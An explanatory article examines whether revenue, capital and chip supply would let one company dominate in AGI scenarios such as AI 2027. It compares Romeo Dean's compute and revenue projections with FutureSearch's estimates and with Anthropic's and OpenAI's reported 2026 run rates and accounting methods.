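# Revenue, capital and computing power behind the single leading company in AGI scenarios

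## AGI scenarios and the loop from revenue to computing power

*AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do complex knowledge work at least as well as people. An AGI scenario is a detailed, dated story of how such systems might arrive, including which company trains which model in which month, how many chips that takes, what the model earns and how governments react. Writers offer these scenarios as forecasts or plausible paths, and often center them on one leading company that earns money, raises capital and builds fast enough to stay ahead of everyone else. Whether markets would let one company do that is a financial question, much of which can be answered from company accounts and estimates of chip supply.

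### Who wrote the scenarios, and why they follow one company

The best-known scenario is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), which the nonprofit AI Futures Project published on April 3, 2025. It runs from clumsy AI assistants in mid-2025 to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best human at every cognitive task, by the end of 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit, worked on it with Eli Lifland, a competitive forecaster; Thomas Larsen, who had founded a policy group; and Romeo Dean, a computer science student at Harvard. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it readable. The team wrote the scenario one period at a time, asking what would happen next, and after reaching an ending scrapped the draft and started over. According to the web edition, they also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises (role-played war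 games) and comments from more than 100 people. The team later explained on the site that 2027 was their single most likely year when they published, and that their median dates were somewhat later.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had also worked at OpenAI, released the book-length essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. In its summary, which the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024) reprinted, he calls AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and expects fast-growing AI revenue to draw in many trillions of dollars. The chapter on this is titled "Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster". Aschenbrenner later founded an AI-focused investment fund that manages over $1.5 billion, according to Aalborg University, so the essay is also close to an investment thesis.

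The focus on one leading company is partly a storytelling choice. Kokotajlo and colleagues wanted to be concrete without singling out a real business, so they invented one, OpenBrain, and placed its rivals three to nine months behind. In *Compute Forecast*, the supplement on chips, Dean (2025) assumed that OpenAI would be the leader in 2027 and presented the resulting numbers only as an illustration.

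The other part is a prediction, so unlike the storytelling device, it needs evidence. OpenBrain uses its models for AI research, and by early 2026 its algorithms improve 50% faster than they would without that help, and faster than its competitors' do. Better models speed up the research that produces the next models, so a small lead compounds.

Other scenario writers leave open whether a single actor dominates or several compete. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, made this one of the two unknowns behind the five scenarios in *The future of AI*. In one scenario, "Big AI", a few companies share control of the market. In another, the top company makes a breakthrough, rivals hire away its researchers, and a competitor matches the result four months later.

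The AI 2027 team has itself moved some way from the picture of a clear front-runner. In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), they judged the race closer than they had predicted, with a lead of zero to two months between the top American companies. Their follow-up, which Semafor names as *AI 2040: Plan A*, goes further: Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that it recommends several companies in several countries scaling up slowly instead of racing. (That is advice about what should happen, though, not a forecast that it will.)

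### The loop, link by link

Compute is the computing power of the chips that companies use to train, study and run AI models. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, writing for the research group Epoch AI, describe a "compute feedback loop" in which better AI brings in more revenue, revenue buys more compute, and compute yields better AI. Outside investors supply much of the money, so it helps to give capital its own place:

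better model → more revenue → more capital → more compute → better model

Every frontier developer, meaning a company or division that trains the most capable models, runs some version of this loop. A developer can lose some of the gain at every step, and it pulls ahead only if it keeps more at each step than its rivals do.

In the first step of the loop, developers sell access to their models through subscriptions and usage charges, and a model that can do a new kind of work attracts new buyers. You and Bye point to coding agents, programs that write and change software with little supervision, which seem to have crossed a threshold around the time Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in late 2025. Anthropic's annualized revenue more than tripled in the following quarter. But a revenue lead may not last, because many buyers practice multi-homing, or using several competing providers at once, and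 can shift work to whichever model is better or cheaper that month. OpenAI, for example, had more revenue than Anthropic until Anthropic overtook it.

A developer must then use its revenue to raise capital. It needs chips before the customers who will use them have paid, so it asks investors and lenders for the money, and fast-growing sales are its best argument. Even in Dean's projection, the leader's compute costs exceed its revenue through 2025. But one developer's sales growth is also evidence that AI sells in general, which a rival can show to its own backers, and an investor may back several developers at once. In AI 2027, while OpenBrain builds record-breaking data centers, other companies invest heavily in their own, hoping to keep pace.

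Money reaches competitors most visibly through the third arrow, from capital to compute. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from hyperscalers, the largest data center operators, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Google rents chips to both while training its own Gemini models. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Anthropic agreed in the spring of 2026 to rent an entire data center, Colossus 1, and part of a second from xAI, which trains a competing model and now belongs to SpaceX. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year, more than it spent on all its compute in 2025.

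A developer may also choose to spend less than it could. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in a December 2025 interview with Fortune (2026), "I'd rather have the largest revenue than the largest data center".

The last step is turning compute into a better model, and only part of a company's compute is used for this. Dean estimated that OpenAI used about 40% of its compute on training runs in 2024 and about a third on serving customers, which brings in money but doesn't directly improve the model. Knowledge also leaks at this stage, because researchers change employers and take their ideas with them. Epoch AI also notes that open-weight models such as DeepSeek's, which anyone can download and run, are not too far behind in quality, so some followers evidently get similar results with less compute.

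In AI 2027, OpenBrain shortens this loop by early 2027 by keeping its best model off the market and using it for research, so that one model helps build the next without customers or investors in between. This avoids some of the losses in the loop, but OpenBrain still needs money because its automated researchers have to wait for chips to run their experiments.

### Four pairs of figures that are easy to mix up

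Run-rate revenue is recent revenue, usually a month's, scaled up to a full year. Anthropic's was about $81 billion at the end of October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). The company annualizes 28 days of usage charges and one month of subscriptions, and it warns that actual revenue may differ materially. It earned $33.2 billion over the first nine months of the year. If it earned at the October rate for the last three months, that would add about $20 billion, for a total of roughly $53 billion. The faster a company grows, the further its run rate exceeds its revenue for the year, so comparing its run rate with a rival's annual revenue makes it look larger relative to the rival than it is.

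Capital expenditure (capex) is money spent on long-lived assets such as data centers and chips. Rent is usually an operating cost. Suppose a cloud company records $10 billion of capex for chips, and a developer records a cost of $3 billion a year for renting them. Adding the two figures would count the same chips twice.

Compute commitments further complicate the comparison because their totals can cover many years of spending. They are contracts to buy or lease future capacity, and some are take-or-pay, so the developer owes a minimum even if the chips sit idle. EconoTimes put Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute, at $900.9 billion. These obligations run as far as 2045, and only about $70.7 billion fell due in the twelve months after September 2026.

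Owning compute also differs from using it. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, while OpenAI rented nearly all of what it used. But Google rents out many of its chips and runs other services on many of the rest. Epoch AI could not tell whether Google DeepMind, the division that trains Gemini, had more compute available than OpenAI. Here, "compute share" means the share of the world's AI compute that a company uses, unless a figure is described as ownership.

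Computing power is usually measured in H100-equivalents (H100e), where one H100e is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, the standard high-end AI chip of 2024. Counting chips would be misleading because newer ones are more powerful. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, equal to 2 million H100e, or 2.5 per chip. The number of chips had risen about 65% in three months, while their total computing power had doubled.

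The conversion to H100e is imprecise, because most authors compare peak arithmetic speed and they don't all assume the same numerical precision. On Dean's figures, Nvidia's B200 is equivalent to 2.5 H100s in arithmetic speed but only 2.2 in memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data. Memory bandwidth is the better guide to how fast a chip runs a finished model. H100e totals from different authors may therefore not match, and a difference of 10% or 20% between companies means little.

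### Three claims about spending

Arguments about a dominant AI company tend to slide between three claims:

1. Spending on AI becomes enormous.
2. A few companies account for most of it.
3. One company spends far more than the next.

Only the third claim, if true, would give a single leader dominance through spending. The key measure is the spending gap, the ratio of the leader's spending on compute to that of its closest rival. Suppose the industry spends $1 trillion in a year, $800 billion of it by five developers, which would make the first two claims true. If each of the five spends $160 billion, the spending gap is 1 and none of them leads. If one spends $400 billion and the other four spend $100 billion each, the gap is 4, and the leader can train models and run experiments on a scale that no rival can afford.

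Fast growth alone doesn't increase a leader's proportional advantage in spending. If two developers spend $20 billion and $18 billion, and both triple their spending two years running, they end up at $180 billion and $162 billion. The difference grows from $2 billion to $18 billion, but the ratio stays at about 1.1. How much a given ratio matters depends on how much capability the extra compute adds.

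The evidence is much stronger for some of the three claims than for others. The first is well supported. Epoch AI expected capex on AI chips and data centers to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion during 2026, almost 1% of world output. *Situational Awareness* makes a claim of this kind in forecasting trillions of dollars of spending, and so far that forecast looks right.

Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute together probably used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. That may soon change, since OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the industry as a whole. In a deliberately naive case that Epoch AI works through, the top two go from 20% of the world's compute to about 80% within five years, though they could still be evenly matched at 40% each.

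AI 2027 relies less on the third idea, that one company outspends the rest, than its reputation suggests. Dean's forecast for the end of 2027 gives the leader 20% of the world's compute and Google's AGI effort 16%, a ratio of 1.25, though compute is only a rough stand-in for spending. OpenBrain, the leading company in the scenario, gets most of its lead from models that speed up its own research. A reader could therefore reject the idea that one company will outspend the rest and still believe much of the scenario. Even someone who accepts every forecast of huge AI budgets could expect a close race.

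In late November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were close together at the front of the AI race. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter comparison *AI*, put Anthropic's revenue run rate at $81 billion and OpenAI's on course for about $70 billion, valued each company at around $1.2 trillion, and found their best public models level on Epoch AI's capability index. Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division were also spending heavily, and SpaceX owned the world's largest AI data center.

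## What AI 2027 assumes about its leading company's money and chips

The figures for OpenBrain's money and chips come almost entirely from Dean's *Compute Forecast*. It estimates how many AI chips the industry can make, then who will use them, what the leader will do with its share, and finally what that costs and what the leader earns. Revenue comes last, even though it is supposed to pay for the chips in the scenario. Dean extrapolates the leader's sales from one trend and its compute from others. The two grow at similar speeds, but no step of the calculation derives compute from sales. The forecast therefore shows that the projected sales could pay for the projected compute, but not that customers and investors would actually supply the money.

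### From world chip production to the leader's share

Dean expects the world's stock of AI compute to grow from about 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027, or about 2.25 times a year. That rate is the product of two trends: a chip of a given size becomes 1.35 times as powerful each year, and manufacturers produce 1.65 times as much chip area. Growth in chip area is limited by the supply of high-bandwidth memory and by advanced packaging, the step that joins processors to memory. Dean expects raw capacity for both to double every year, then divides that growth by 1.2 because newer chips are harder to make. Dean does not expect a shortage of wafers, the silicon discs that chips are cut from, to be a constraint before 2028, because AI chips took up at most 3% of the relevant production lines at TSMC, the main manufacturer, in 2023.

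Next comes the leader's part. At the end of 2024 OpenAI was using about 460,000 H100e, roughly 5% of the world's total. Dean has the leader at 20% three years later, so its share grows about 1.5 times a year:

2.25 (world compute) × 1.5 (leader's share) ≈ 3.4 times a year

Over three years that comes to a factor of about 40.

The second factor can't last, because a company that held 20% of the world's compute at the end of 2027 and kept growing its share 1.5 times a year would have all of it four years later. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* argues more generally that once the top developers use much of the world's compute, their growth depends on how fast the whole industry can produce more. So even if every number in Dean's forecast is right, the growth rate of 3.4 times a year applies only to the catching-up period.

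Shares can move so quickly because most of the chips are new, so a compute lead depends mostly on the latest year's orders. Of the 100 million H100e that Dean expects at the end of 2027, manufacturers produce 60 million that year. OpenBrain has about 14% of world compute during 2026 and early 2027, which is 5.6 million of the 40 million H100e that exist at the end of 2026. To reach 20 million a year later, it needs about 14 million more, just under a quarter of the year's production. That leaves three quarters of the new chips for everyone else, enough for a rival to overtake it. A company that starts 2027 with 10% of the world's compute and secures 30% of that year's chips ends with 22%, compared with OpenBrain's 20%.

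### The leader among its rivals

Dean uses OpenAI to represent the leader in the breakdown by company. For Google, Meta and China, the shares below count only the compute used to develop AGI, so they exclude Google's chips for search and advertising.

| Share of world AI compute used | End of 2024 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (as leader) | 5% | 20% |
| Google | 6% | 16% |
| xAI | 2% | 12% |
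| Anthropic | 4% | 11% |
| Meta | 4% | 6% |
| Five US developers together | 21% | 65% |
| China | 2–3% | 12% |

The leader has 20% of the world's compute, and the five American developers, including the leader, have 65%. The leader therefore has about 31% of the five developers' compute, and its competitors' programs have more than two thirds. The xAI figure in that total looks a bit high, because Dean describes xAI as using only chips it owns and elsewhere gives it 9% of the world's total. With 9%, the leader's share of the five developers' compute would be 32%.

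Most of OpenBrain's rise in the table comes from a shift that benefits frontier developers in general. Its share of world compute quadruples, but the five developers' combined share also triples, from 21% to 65%, as they take up chips that would otherwise have gone to ordinary cloud customers, recommendation systems and smaller companies. A second-placed company would gain from this shift too. Within the group, OpenBrain's share rises only from 24% to 31%, a factor of 1.3.

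The gap could be somewhat wider in money than in chips, because Google pays less for its compute. Dean estimates that in 2024 Microsoft spent about $39,000 on servers for each H100e it added, while Google, which designs its own TPU chips, spent only $22,000. For 2025 he projects $23,000 for Microsoft and $20,000 for Google. If the 2025 ratio held, a leader whose chips Microsoft bought would have to outspend Google by more than 40% to have 25% more compute. That spending gap would reflect the leader's higher costs as well as its additional compute.

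In the scenario, OpenBrain has 20% of the world's compute in August 2027, and all American companies together have 70%. The White House worries about losing the lead to China, so it draws up a plan to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to seize the trailing companies' data centers and give them to OpenBrain. That would raise OpenBrain's share to 50%, a level the scenario doesn't have it reach through the market alone.

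### Why the leader gets ahead at all

Much of Dean's reasoning is about why AI developers as a group gain compute relative to everyone else. Microsoft and Amazon build aggressively because their customers OpenAI and Anthropic start to earn tens of billions of dollars a year. Google raises the share of its compute that goes to AGI from about 30% to 90%, and Meta from 30% to 80%. Smaller cloud companies have less reason to expand and get crowded out. Meta's share of company-owned chips falls from 12% to 9% because it gives away most of its models and earns less from them.

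The case for one company pulling ahead of the others is much shorter. For 2024, Dean puts Anthropic slightly behind OpenAI in compute because it had lower revenue and fewer users, and therefore less access to capital. For later years, a footnote cites the compute feedback loop and the research speedup as reasons a lead should compound. The same footnote calls this "a relatively high point of uncertainty" and adds that the projections for the leading company can be read as describing the top one to three. This weakens the case considerably, because if three companies match the description, all three have compounding leads and the forecast gives no reason to expect one of them to pull ahead.

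*Concentrating Intelligence*, a paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, finds significant economies of scale and scope in large AI models, which may push the market toward fewer companies in future. Training a model costs the same however many people use it, so a company with more customers has a lower training cost per customer. A model that writes code can also answer legal questions without anyone paying for a second one. But the paper also describes the present competition among the leading companies as fierce. Economies of scale give small developers a reason to drop out, but they do much less to put one large company ahead of another when both can afford the training run.

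### Revenue and compute costs

Here is the leader's income and compute bill as Dean projects them. The last column is a simple subtraction.

| Year | Revenue | Compute cost | Revenue minus compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $1 billion | $1.8 billion | −$0.8 billion |
| 2024 | $4 billion | $6 billion | −$2 billion |
| 2025 | $14 billion | $16 billion | −$2 billion |
| 2026 | $45 billion | $40 billion | $5 billion |
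| 2027 | $140 billion | $100 billion | $40 billion |

The revenue projection starts from OpenAI's sales in 2023 and 2024, which quadrupled from one year to the next. Dean assumes this growth slows gradually to a little over threefold a year, expecting businesses to pay well for AI agents that work like remote employees. The forecasting company FutureSearch separately sketched how a leading company might reach $100 billion a year in revenue by mid-2027. The cost projection is based on the compute projection. If the leader's compute grows 3.4 times a year and a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much computing each year, spending has to grow about 2.4 times a year.

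On these figures, the leader needs little outside money for compute. Its compute costs exceed its revenue by $4.8 billion over three years, and it earns that back in 2026. But the table leaves out salaries and all other costs besides compute. In the scenario, for example, OpenBrain spends billions of dollars paying people to record themselves solving long tasks, so that its models can learn from the recordings.

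Dean's forecast also contains a second set of costs, in a table about how the leader uses its compute. This set puts the bill at $30 billion for 2026 instead of $40 billion, and its four quarters for 2027 add up to $120 billion instead of $100 billion. The two-year totals are close, at $150 billion in the second set and $140 billion in the first, so the sets differ mainly in timing. The first set looks more coherent, because Dean expects computing to keep getting cheaper, though more slowly. Dividing each year's bill by the average number of H100e in use gives the cost of running one for a year. This falls from $10,000 in 2026 to about $9,300 in 2027 in the first set, but rises from $7,500 to about $11,200 in the second. The second set's higher bill for 2027 would halve the leader's surplus that year to $20 billion.

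So far the leader has rented its compute. Late in 2026 it begins to build its own data centers, and Dean estimates that about $90 billion will buy it around 6% of the world's AI compute by the end of 2027. This matches his other figures, since 6% of 100 million H100e is 6 million, which would cost $90 billion at his 2027 price of $15,000 each. That price covers servers and networking but not buildings, cooling and power supply, which would add about a tenth, going by his totals for the whole world. Any chips bought in 2026 would also cost more, at $20,000 per H100e. The whole project would probably cost somewhat more than $100 billion, before the cost of designing its own chips.

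Dean ties the decision to build to run-rate revenue of $50 billion at the end of 2026, which doesn't quite fit the revenue table. A company that earned $45 billion in 2026 and $140 billion in 2027 would have a run rate closer to $75 billion at the turn of the year. It is also unclear whether the annual compute costs include the $90 billion. If they don't, the combined surplus of 2026 and 2027 covers only half of it, and the leader has to raise the rest. The leader would still own only 6 million of the 20 million H100e it uses and rent the other 14 million, largely from companies that also develop AI.

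### Fewer chips for customers, more revenue

OpenBrain's use of its compute changes a great deal in 2027. AI 2027 has one ending in which the race continues and another in which the company slows down, and the last column below covers the first.

| Share of the leader's compute | 2024 | 2026 | First quarter of 2027 | Last quarter of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 30% | 20% |
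| Generating training data | 20% | 20% | 27% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 6% | 14% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 28% | 20% | 13% |
| Monitoring AI systems | 2% | 2% | 3% | 4% |

Experiments gain the most compute because the automated researchers have to wait for them. In Dean's projection, compute for experiments grows from about 10,000 H100e in 2024 to over 5 million by the end of 2027, while the share used to run the AI researchers stays at 6%.

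The leading company devotes a smaller share of its compute to customers in 2027 to make room for other uses, but its total compute grows so much that customers still get more on average over the year. In 2026 it uses 28% of an average 4 million H100e to serve them, or 1.1 million. In 2027 the average is 1.8 million. That is 1.6 times as much compute for customers, while revenue grows 3.1 times.

Each H100e that serves customers must therefore earn almost twice as much, about $78,000 in 2027 against $40,000 in 2026. The forecast's earlier years don't point to such a jump, since the same calculation gives about $48,000 for 2024 and $47,000 for 2025. Dean calls the growth in customer-serving compute "roughly proportional" to the growth in revenue, which is fair for the three years from 2024 taken together but hides the jump in the last one. At the 2026 rate, the leader would earn about $73 billion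 in 2027 and fall $27 billion short of its compute bill, instead of having $40 billion to spare. To earn the full $140 billion at that rate, it would have to keep about a third of its compute for customers, as in 2024, and give up most of the extra experiments.

Cheaper models are part of how both could hold in the scenario. OpenBrain releases Agent-1-mini in late 2026 and Agent-3-mini in July 2027, each ten times cheaper than the full model it is based on. If a task takes a tenth of the compute and OpenBrain charges a fifth of the old price, revenue per chip doubles. Dean also suggests that companies and institutions might pay high prices for early access to especially sensitive models, such as ones for cyber defense. That could bring in a lot of money without many chips.

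So the doubling is plausible given the technical progress in the story, but keeping the money is harder. A seller keeps a saving of this kind only while customers have no better alternative. If a rival can offer a similar model at a similar cost, most of the saving goes to buyers through lower prices. OpenBrain is most exposed to this competition in the first half of 2027, when it holds back Agent-2 and then Agent-3 and sells only its 2026 models, while its competitors keep releasing new ones. It doesn't release Agent-3-mini until July, when the trailing companies' products are approaching the automated coder that OpenBrain had in January.

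Moving chips from customers to research also sends some of the customers the leader can no longer serve to its rivals, which then have more revenue to show investors. In AI 2027, the faster research makes up for this loss because it makes OpenBrain's next model so much better. If the research sped up less than the scenario assumes, OpenBrain would have given up part of the market for a smaller improvement.

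### Which figures depend on the story

Dean is not quite consistent about which parts of the forecast are firmer. The summary describes the projections of chip production and of who gets the chips as relatively informed and independent of the scenario. It describes the sections on compute use, automated research and finances as "far more conditional" on AI advancing as quickly as it does in AI 2027. But the finance section is labeled at the top as an informed forecast based on public information.

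Dean's later comments support the summary. Replying to a reader on the forum LessWrong under the name romeo, he wrote that $140 billion for 2027 might even be conservative if AI systems were as capable as those in the story, but he agreed that it would not be a good middle estimate without that condition. The revenue figure therefore can't serve as independent evidence that the story's capabilities are coming. Someone who expects slower progress should lower both the figure and the amount of compute that the leader could pay for out of sales.

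Sales have run ahead of the forecast so far. A member of the group that graded AI 2027's predictions wrote, in an exchange reproduced on the blog Second Thoughts, that revenue was ahead of the predictions, and further ahead than at the time of the grading. On the rough estimate given earlier, Anthropic was heading for about $53 billion in 2026, compared with Dean's $45 billion for the leading company. *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, a scenario with a later takeoff, looks even more cautious in hindsight. It has the top four American companies together approaching $100 billion of annualized AI revenue in 2026, and by the end of October Anthropic's run rate alone was about four fifths of that.

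Another scenario, *Europe 2031*, builds on the same compute forecast but expects annual growth to slow from about 2.2x to 1.25x by 2031, mainly because chipmakers will not have enough of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. It divides the total compute among regions rather than companies, so it has no estimate of a leading company's finances to compare with AI 2027's.

According to romeo, OpenBrain's revenue represents whichever of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google's AI business earns the most, rather than a forecast for OpenAI specifically. This is only approximate, because the company with the best models may not have the most sales. He also didn't think OpenBrain needed a monopoly, only a long enough lead to gain a significant market share.

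The top company's revenue can match or beat Dean's line every year even if no single company stays in front. Suppose one developer earns $4 billion, $12 billion and $30 billion in three successive years, and another earns $1 billion, $9 billion and $45 billion. The highest figures are $4 billion, $12 billion and $45 billion, which look like one company's rapid growth, but the second developer took the lead in the third year. Something similar happened in 2026, when Anthropic overtook OpenAI.

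## How fast a leading developer's revenue can grow

Dean projected the leader's revenue by extending a trend, without specifying what customers would buy. FutureSearch, which helped write parts of AI 2027, supplied that detail. Its *OpenAI Revenue Projections to 2027* starts with OpenAI's run-rate revenue of about $7 billion in early 2025 and looks for a mix of products that could raise it to $100 billion by mid-2027.

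### FutureSearch's path to $100 billion

| Source of run-rate revenue | 2025 | Mid-2027 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumers | $3.8 billion | $14.5 billion | 3.8x |
| Enterprise | $2.3 billion | $17.4 billion | 7.6x |
| Agents | $0.5 billion | $62.6 billion | 125x |
| Total | $6.6 billion | $94.5 billion | 14.3x |

Consumer revenue comes from personal ChatGPT subscriptions, and enterprise revenue comes from tools that help employees work. FutureSearch expects agents to work as assistants, customer service representatives, analysts, software engineers and researchers.

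The three lines add up to $94.5 billion, but FutureSearch gives the total as $99 billion elsewhere in the same piece. The missing $4.5 billion is probably API revenue, which other companies pay to build OpenAI's models into their own software. FutureSearch names it as a fourth source but leaves it out of the table. That omission would also explain why the 2025 column adds up to $6.6 billion instead of $7 billion, since FutureSearch's *OpenAI Revenue, Losses, and Profitability in 2026* (2025) puts API revenue at about $0.5 billion a year in mid-2024.

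Agent revenue matters far more than the discrepancy, because without it OpenAI reaches only about $32 billion. FutureSearch mentions possible prices of $2,000 a month for a simple agent and $10,000 for one that develops software. Agent revenue of $62.6 billion a year would require about 2.6 million agents at the lower price or 520,000 at the higher one. Neither number is absurd compared with the world's office workforce, but OpenAI had almost no revenue from agents in early 2025.

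FutureSearch also argues that record growth keeps getting faster. Microsoft took 28 years to go from $1 billion to $100 billion in annual revenue. Amazon took 18, Google 14, Facebook 11 and ByteDance, which owns TikTok, 6. FutureSearch estimates that the time needed has fallen by about 40% per decade and projects that OpenAI will take four years, from 2023 to 2027.

Four years is slightly ahead of that trend. If the time from $1 billion to $100 billion fell by 40% per decade from Microsoft's 28 years, a company that reached $1 billion in 2023 would take a little over five years and reach $100 billion in 2028. The list includes only companies that reached $100 billion, and a different company set each record, so it is decent evidence that some AI company could grow this fast but weak evidence that OpenAI would.

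FutureSearch didn't expect OpenAI to reach $100 billion in revenue by mid-2027. Its middle forecast in May 2025 was $39 billion, with an 80% chance of revenue between $11 billion and $70 billion. In that forecast, agents bring in only $3.7 billion, mostly from assistants at $200 a month, and nobody is paying for AI software engineers. The $100 billion breakdown covers only where the money could come from if AI advanced as quickly as it does in AI 2027.

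### The objections of 2025

*Comments on “AI 2027”*, a critique posted on LessWrong, called the projection of $140 billion in revenue for 2027 implausible. OpenAI itself didn't expect to pass $125 billion until 2029. FutureSearch had also estimated 27 million paying subscribers for April 2025, when OpenAI had 20 million. The critic took this overestimate as a warning about the rest of the forecast, because early consumer sales were the only part anyone could check yet.

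The critic also thought FutureSearch implicitly assumed that OpenAI would have a near-monopoly in agents, like the one it had in consumer subscriptions. The critic objected that businesses choose software differently from consumers, and that OpenAI had no significant technical advantage to sell them. This objection matters more for the idea of a single dominant company, because it would apply even if the agent market grew as large as FutureSearch expected.

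Dean, replying as romeo, said that a long lead would be enough without a monopoly. He thought the exact breakdown mattered less than the headline calculation, a monthly price multiplied by a number of subscribers. Businesses of about that size already exist, and his example was the Microsoft division that sells office software.

But OpenBrain leads by only three to nine months, and the critic replied that large software contracts often take longer than that to close. The people who sign them also care about many things besides technical quality. On this view, a company could have the best agent for half a year and lose its advantage before most big customers had decided.

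That may be true of payroll systems, but coding agents sold much faster. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the number of Anthropic customers paying at least $100,000 rose from more than 950 to more than 11,900 in the year to September 2026. A short lead can evidently win a lot of business, but Dean's reply doesn't settle whether that business stays after the lead has gone.

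### What Anthropic and OpenAI have earned

At the end of 2025, OpenAI had a revenue run rate of about $20 billion, well ahead of Anthropic, which had grown from $1 billion to $9 billion during the year. The table shows both companies' revenue from then on, as each company counts it.

| Run-rate revenue | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $9 billion | $20 billion |
| May 2026 (Anthropic), June (OpenAI) | $47 billion | $25 billion |
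| End of July (Anthropic), August (OpenAI) | $65 billion | over $40 billion |
| September | $71 billion | almost $50 billion |
| End of October (Anthropic), end of November (OpenAI) | $81 billion | $50 billion |

The $81 billion comes from the second amendment to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission before it sells shares to the public. Ehsan calculated the September figure from the amendment. The earlier Anthropic figures and nearly all of OpenAI's come from press reports, often based on anonymous sources, so they are less reliable.

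Booked revenue, the amount a company records for a period, is a more reliable guide. Anthropic booked $4.73 billion in the first quarter of 2026, as Fortune (2026) reported from documents prepared for investors. It booked $11.6 billion in the second quarter and $17 billion in the third. KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*, a Reuters story, puts OpenAI's revenue at $6.7 billion in the second quarter, the first in which Anthropic's was higher. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* gives $10 billion for the third. Anthropic's revenue was about 1.7 times OpenAI's in both quarters, as each company's revenue grew by nearly half from the second quarter to the third.

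The gap between Anthropic and OpenAI has widened. Anthropic's revenue run rate rose about 14% in October alone, while OpenAI's was no higher at the end of November than two months earlier (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, citing the Wall Street Journal). The Journal attributed OpenAI's lack of growth partly to the poor reception of its newest model, GPT-6.2.

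Even Anthropic's growth has slowed. Its revenue run rate more than tripled in the first three months of 2026, but rose by only 25% in the three months to the end of October. That pace would still multiply revenue by about 2.4 in a year. The company warns in the SEC filing that its run-rate growth will slow, possibly sharply.

### Why OpenAI's revenue was $40 billion, then $70 billion, then $50 billion

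OpenAI's reported revenue run rate varied widely in the autumn of 2026. It was over $40 billion in August. In late September, the Axios article *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) reported that it was nearing $70 billion, up more than 70% since the start of July. Nine days later, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) gave a figure of $50 billion.

By OpenAI's usual method, its September run rate was almost $50 billion. It had given investors the higher figure of $70 billion to allow a more direct comparison with Anthropic, which counts sales through cloud companies differently.

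With that correction, the reports fit together well. Growth of 70% to almost $70 billion by Anthropic's method implies that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $41 billion at the start of July. If the two methods differed by the same proportion then as in September, OpenAI's own figure for early July was about $29 billion. A rise from $29 billion to $50 billion over the quarter would pass $40 billion around the middle of August and average about $40 billion, which matches the quarter's booked revenue of $10 billion when annualized.

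Mills and Reuters reported the October correction as a change in how one month's sales were counted, and neither reported a cut in OpenAI's revenue estimate for 2026. That estimate was about $35 billion, according to Dong Jing's *万亿估值背后的“数字口径游戏”*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn that relays reporting by Bloomberg.

OpenAI can still reach that without any growth in the fourth quarter. Its first-quarter revenue was probably between $5 billion and $6.7 billion, judging by its run rate at the start of the year and its second-quarter revenue. Adding $6.7 billion for the second quarter, $10 billion for the third and $12.5 billion for the fourth gives a total of $34 billion to $36 billion for the year.

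However, Forlini reports that OpenAI's November run rate was about 20% below its internal expectations, which implies a target of a little over $60 billion. Bloomberg had reported that the company expected a run rate near $70 billion by the end of the year. So the $70 billion that Parekh gives for OpenAI in the November comparison either was calculated by Anthropic's method or was a year-end target that OpenAI will probably miss.

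### Run rate against revenue, gross against net

Two differences in accounting make these figures hard to compare. The first is the gap between run rate and booked revenue. If a company's run rate grows steadily by a factor of *g* over a year, the revenue it books that year is this fraction of its final run rate:

(1 − 1/*g*) / ln *g*

A company whose run rate doubles at a steady pace over a year books revenue equal to 72% of its year-end run rate. The fraction is 61% for a company that triples and 40% for one that grows ninefold. Anthropic's growth in 2025 was less even. It booked about $4.6 billion and ended the year with a run rate above $9 billion, so its fraction was about half.

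Anthropic's run rate is also sensitive to a single good month because it is based on only about four weeks of sales. As Ehsan points out, holidays can affect the figure, and it can include charges to customers whom Anthropic later finds to have broken its rules. OpenAI declined to tell Fortune how it calculates its run rate.

The second difference is in how the companies count sales through partners. Many businesses buy Claude, Anthropic's model, through a cloud company such as Amazon, which keeps part of the payment. If a customer pays $100 and the cloud company keeps $16, the developer has $84 left however it books the sale. Anthropic uses gross booking, so it records $100 of revenue and a $16 expense. OpenAI uses net booking for certain partner sales, so it would record only its $84 share as revenue.

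Accounting rules allow both. In Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), the accounting professor Francine McKenna explains that the choice depends on who controls the customer relationship and is responsible for delivering the product. Anthropic considers itself the seller in these transactions.

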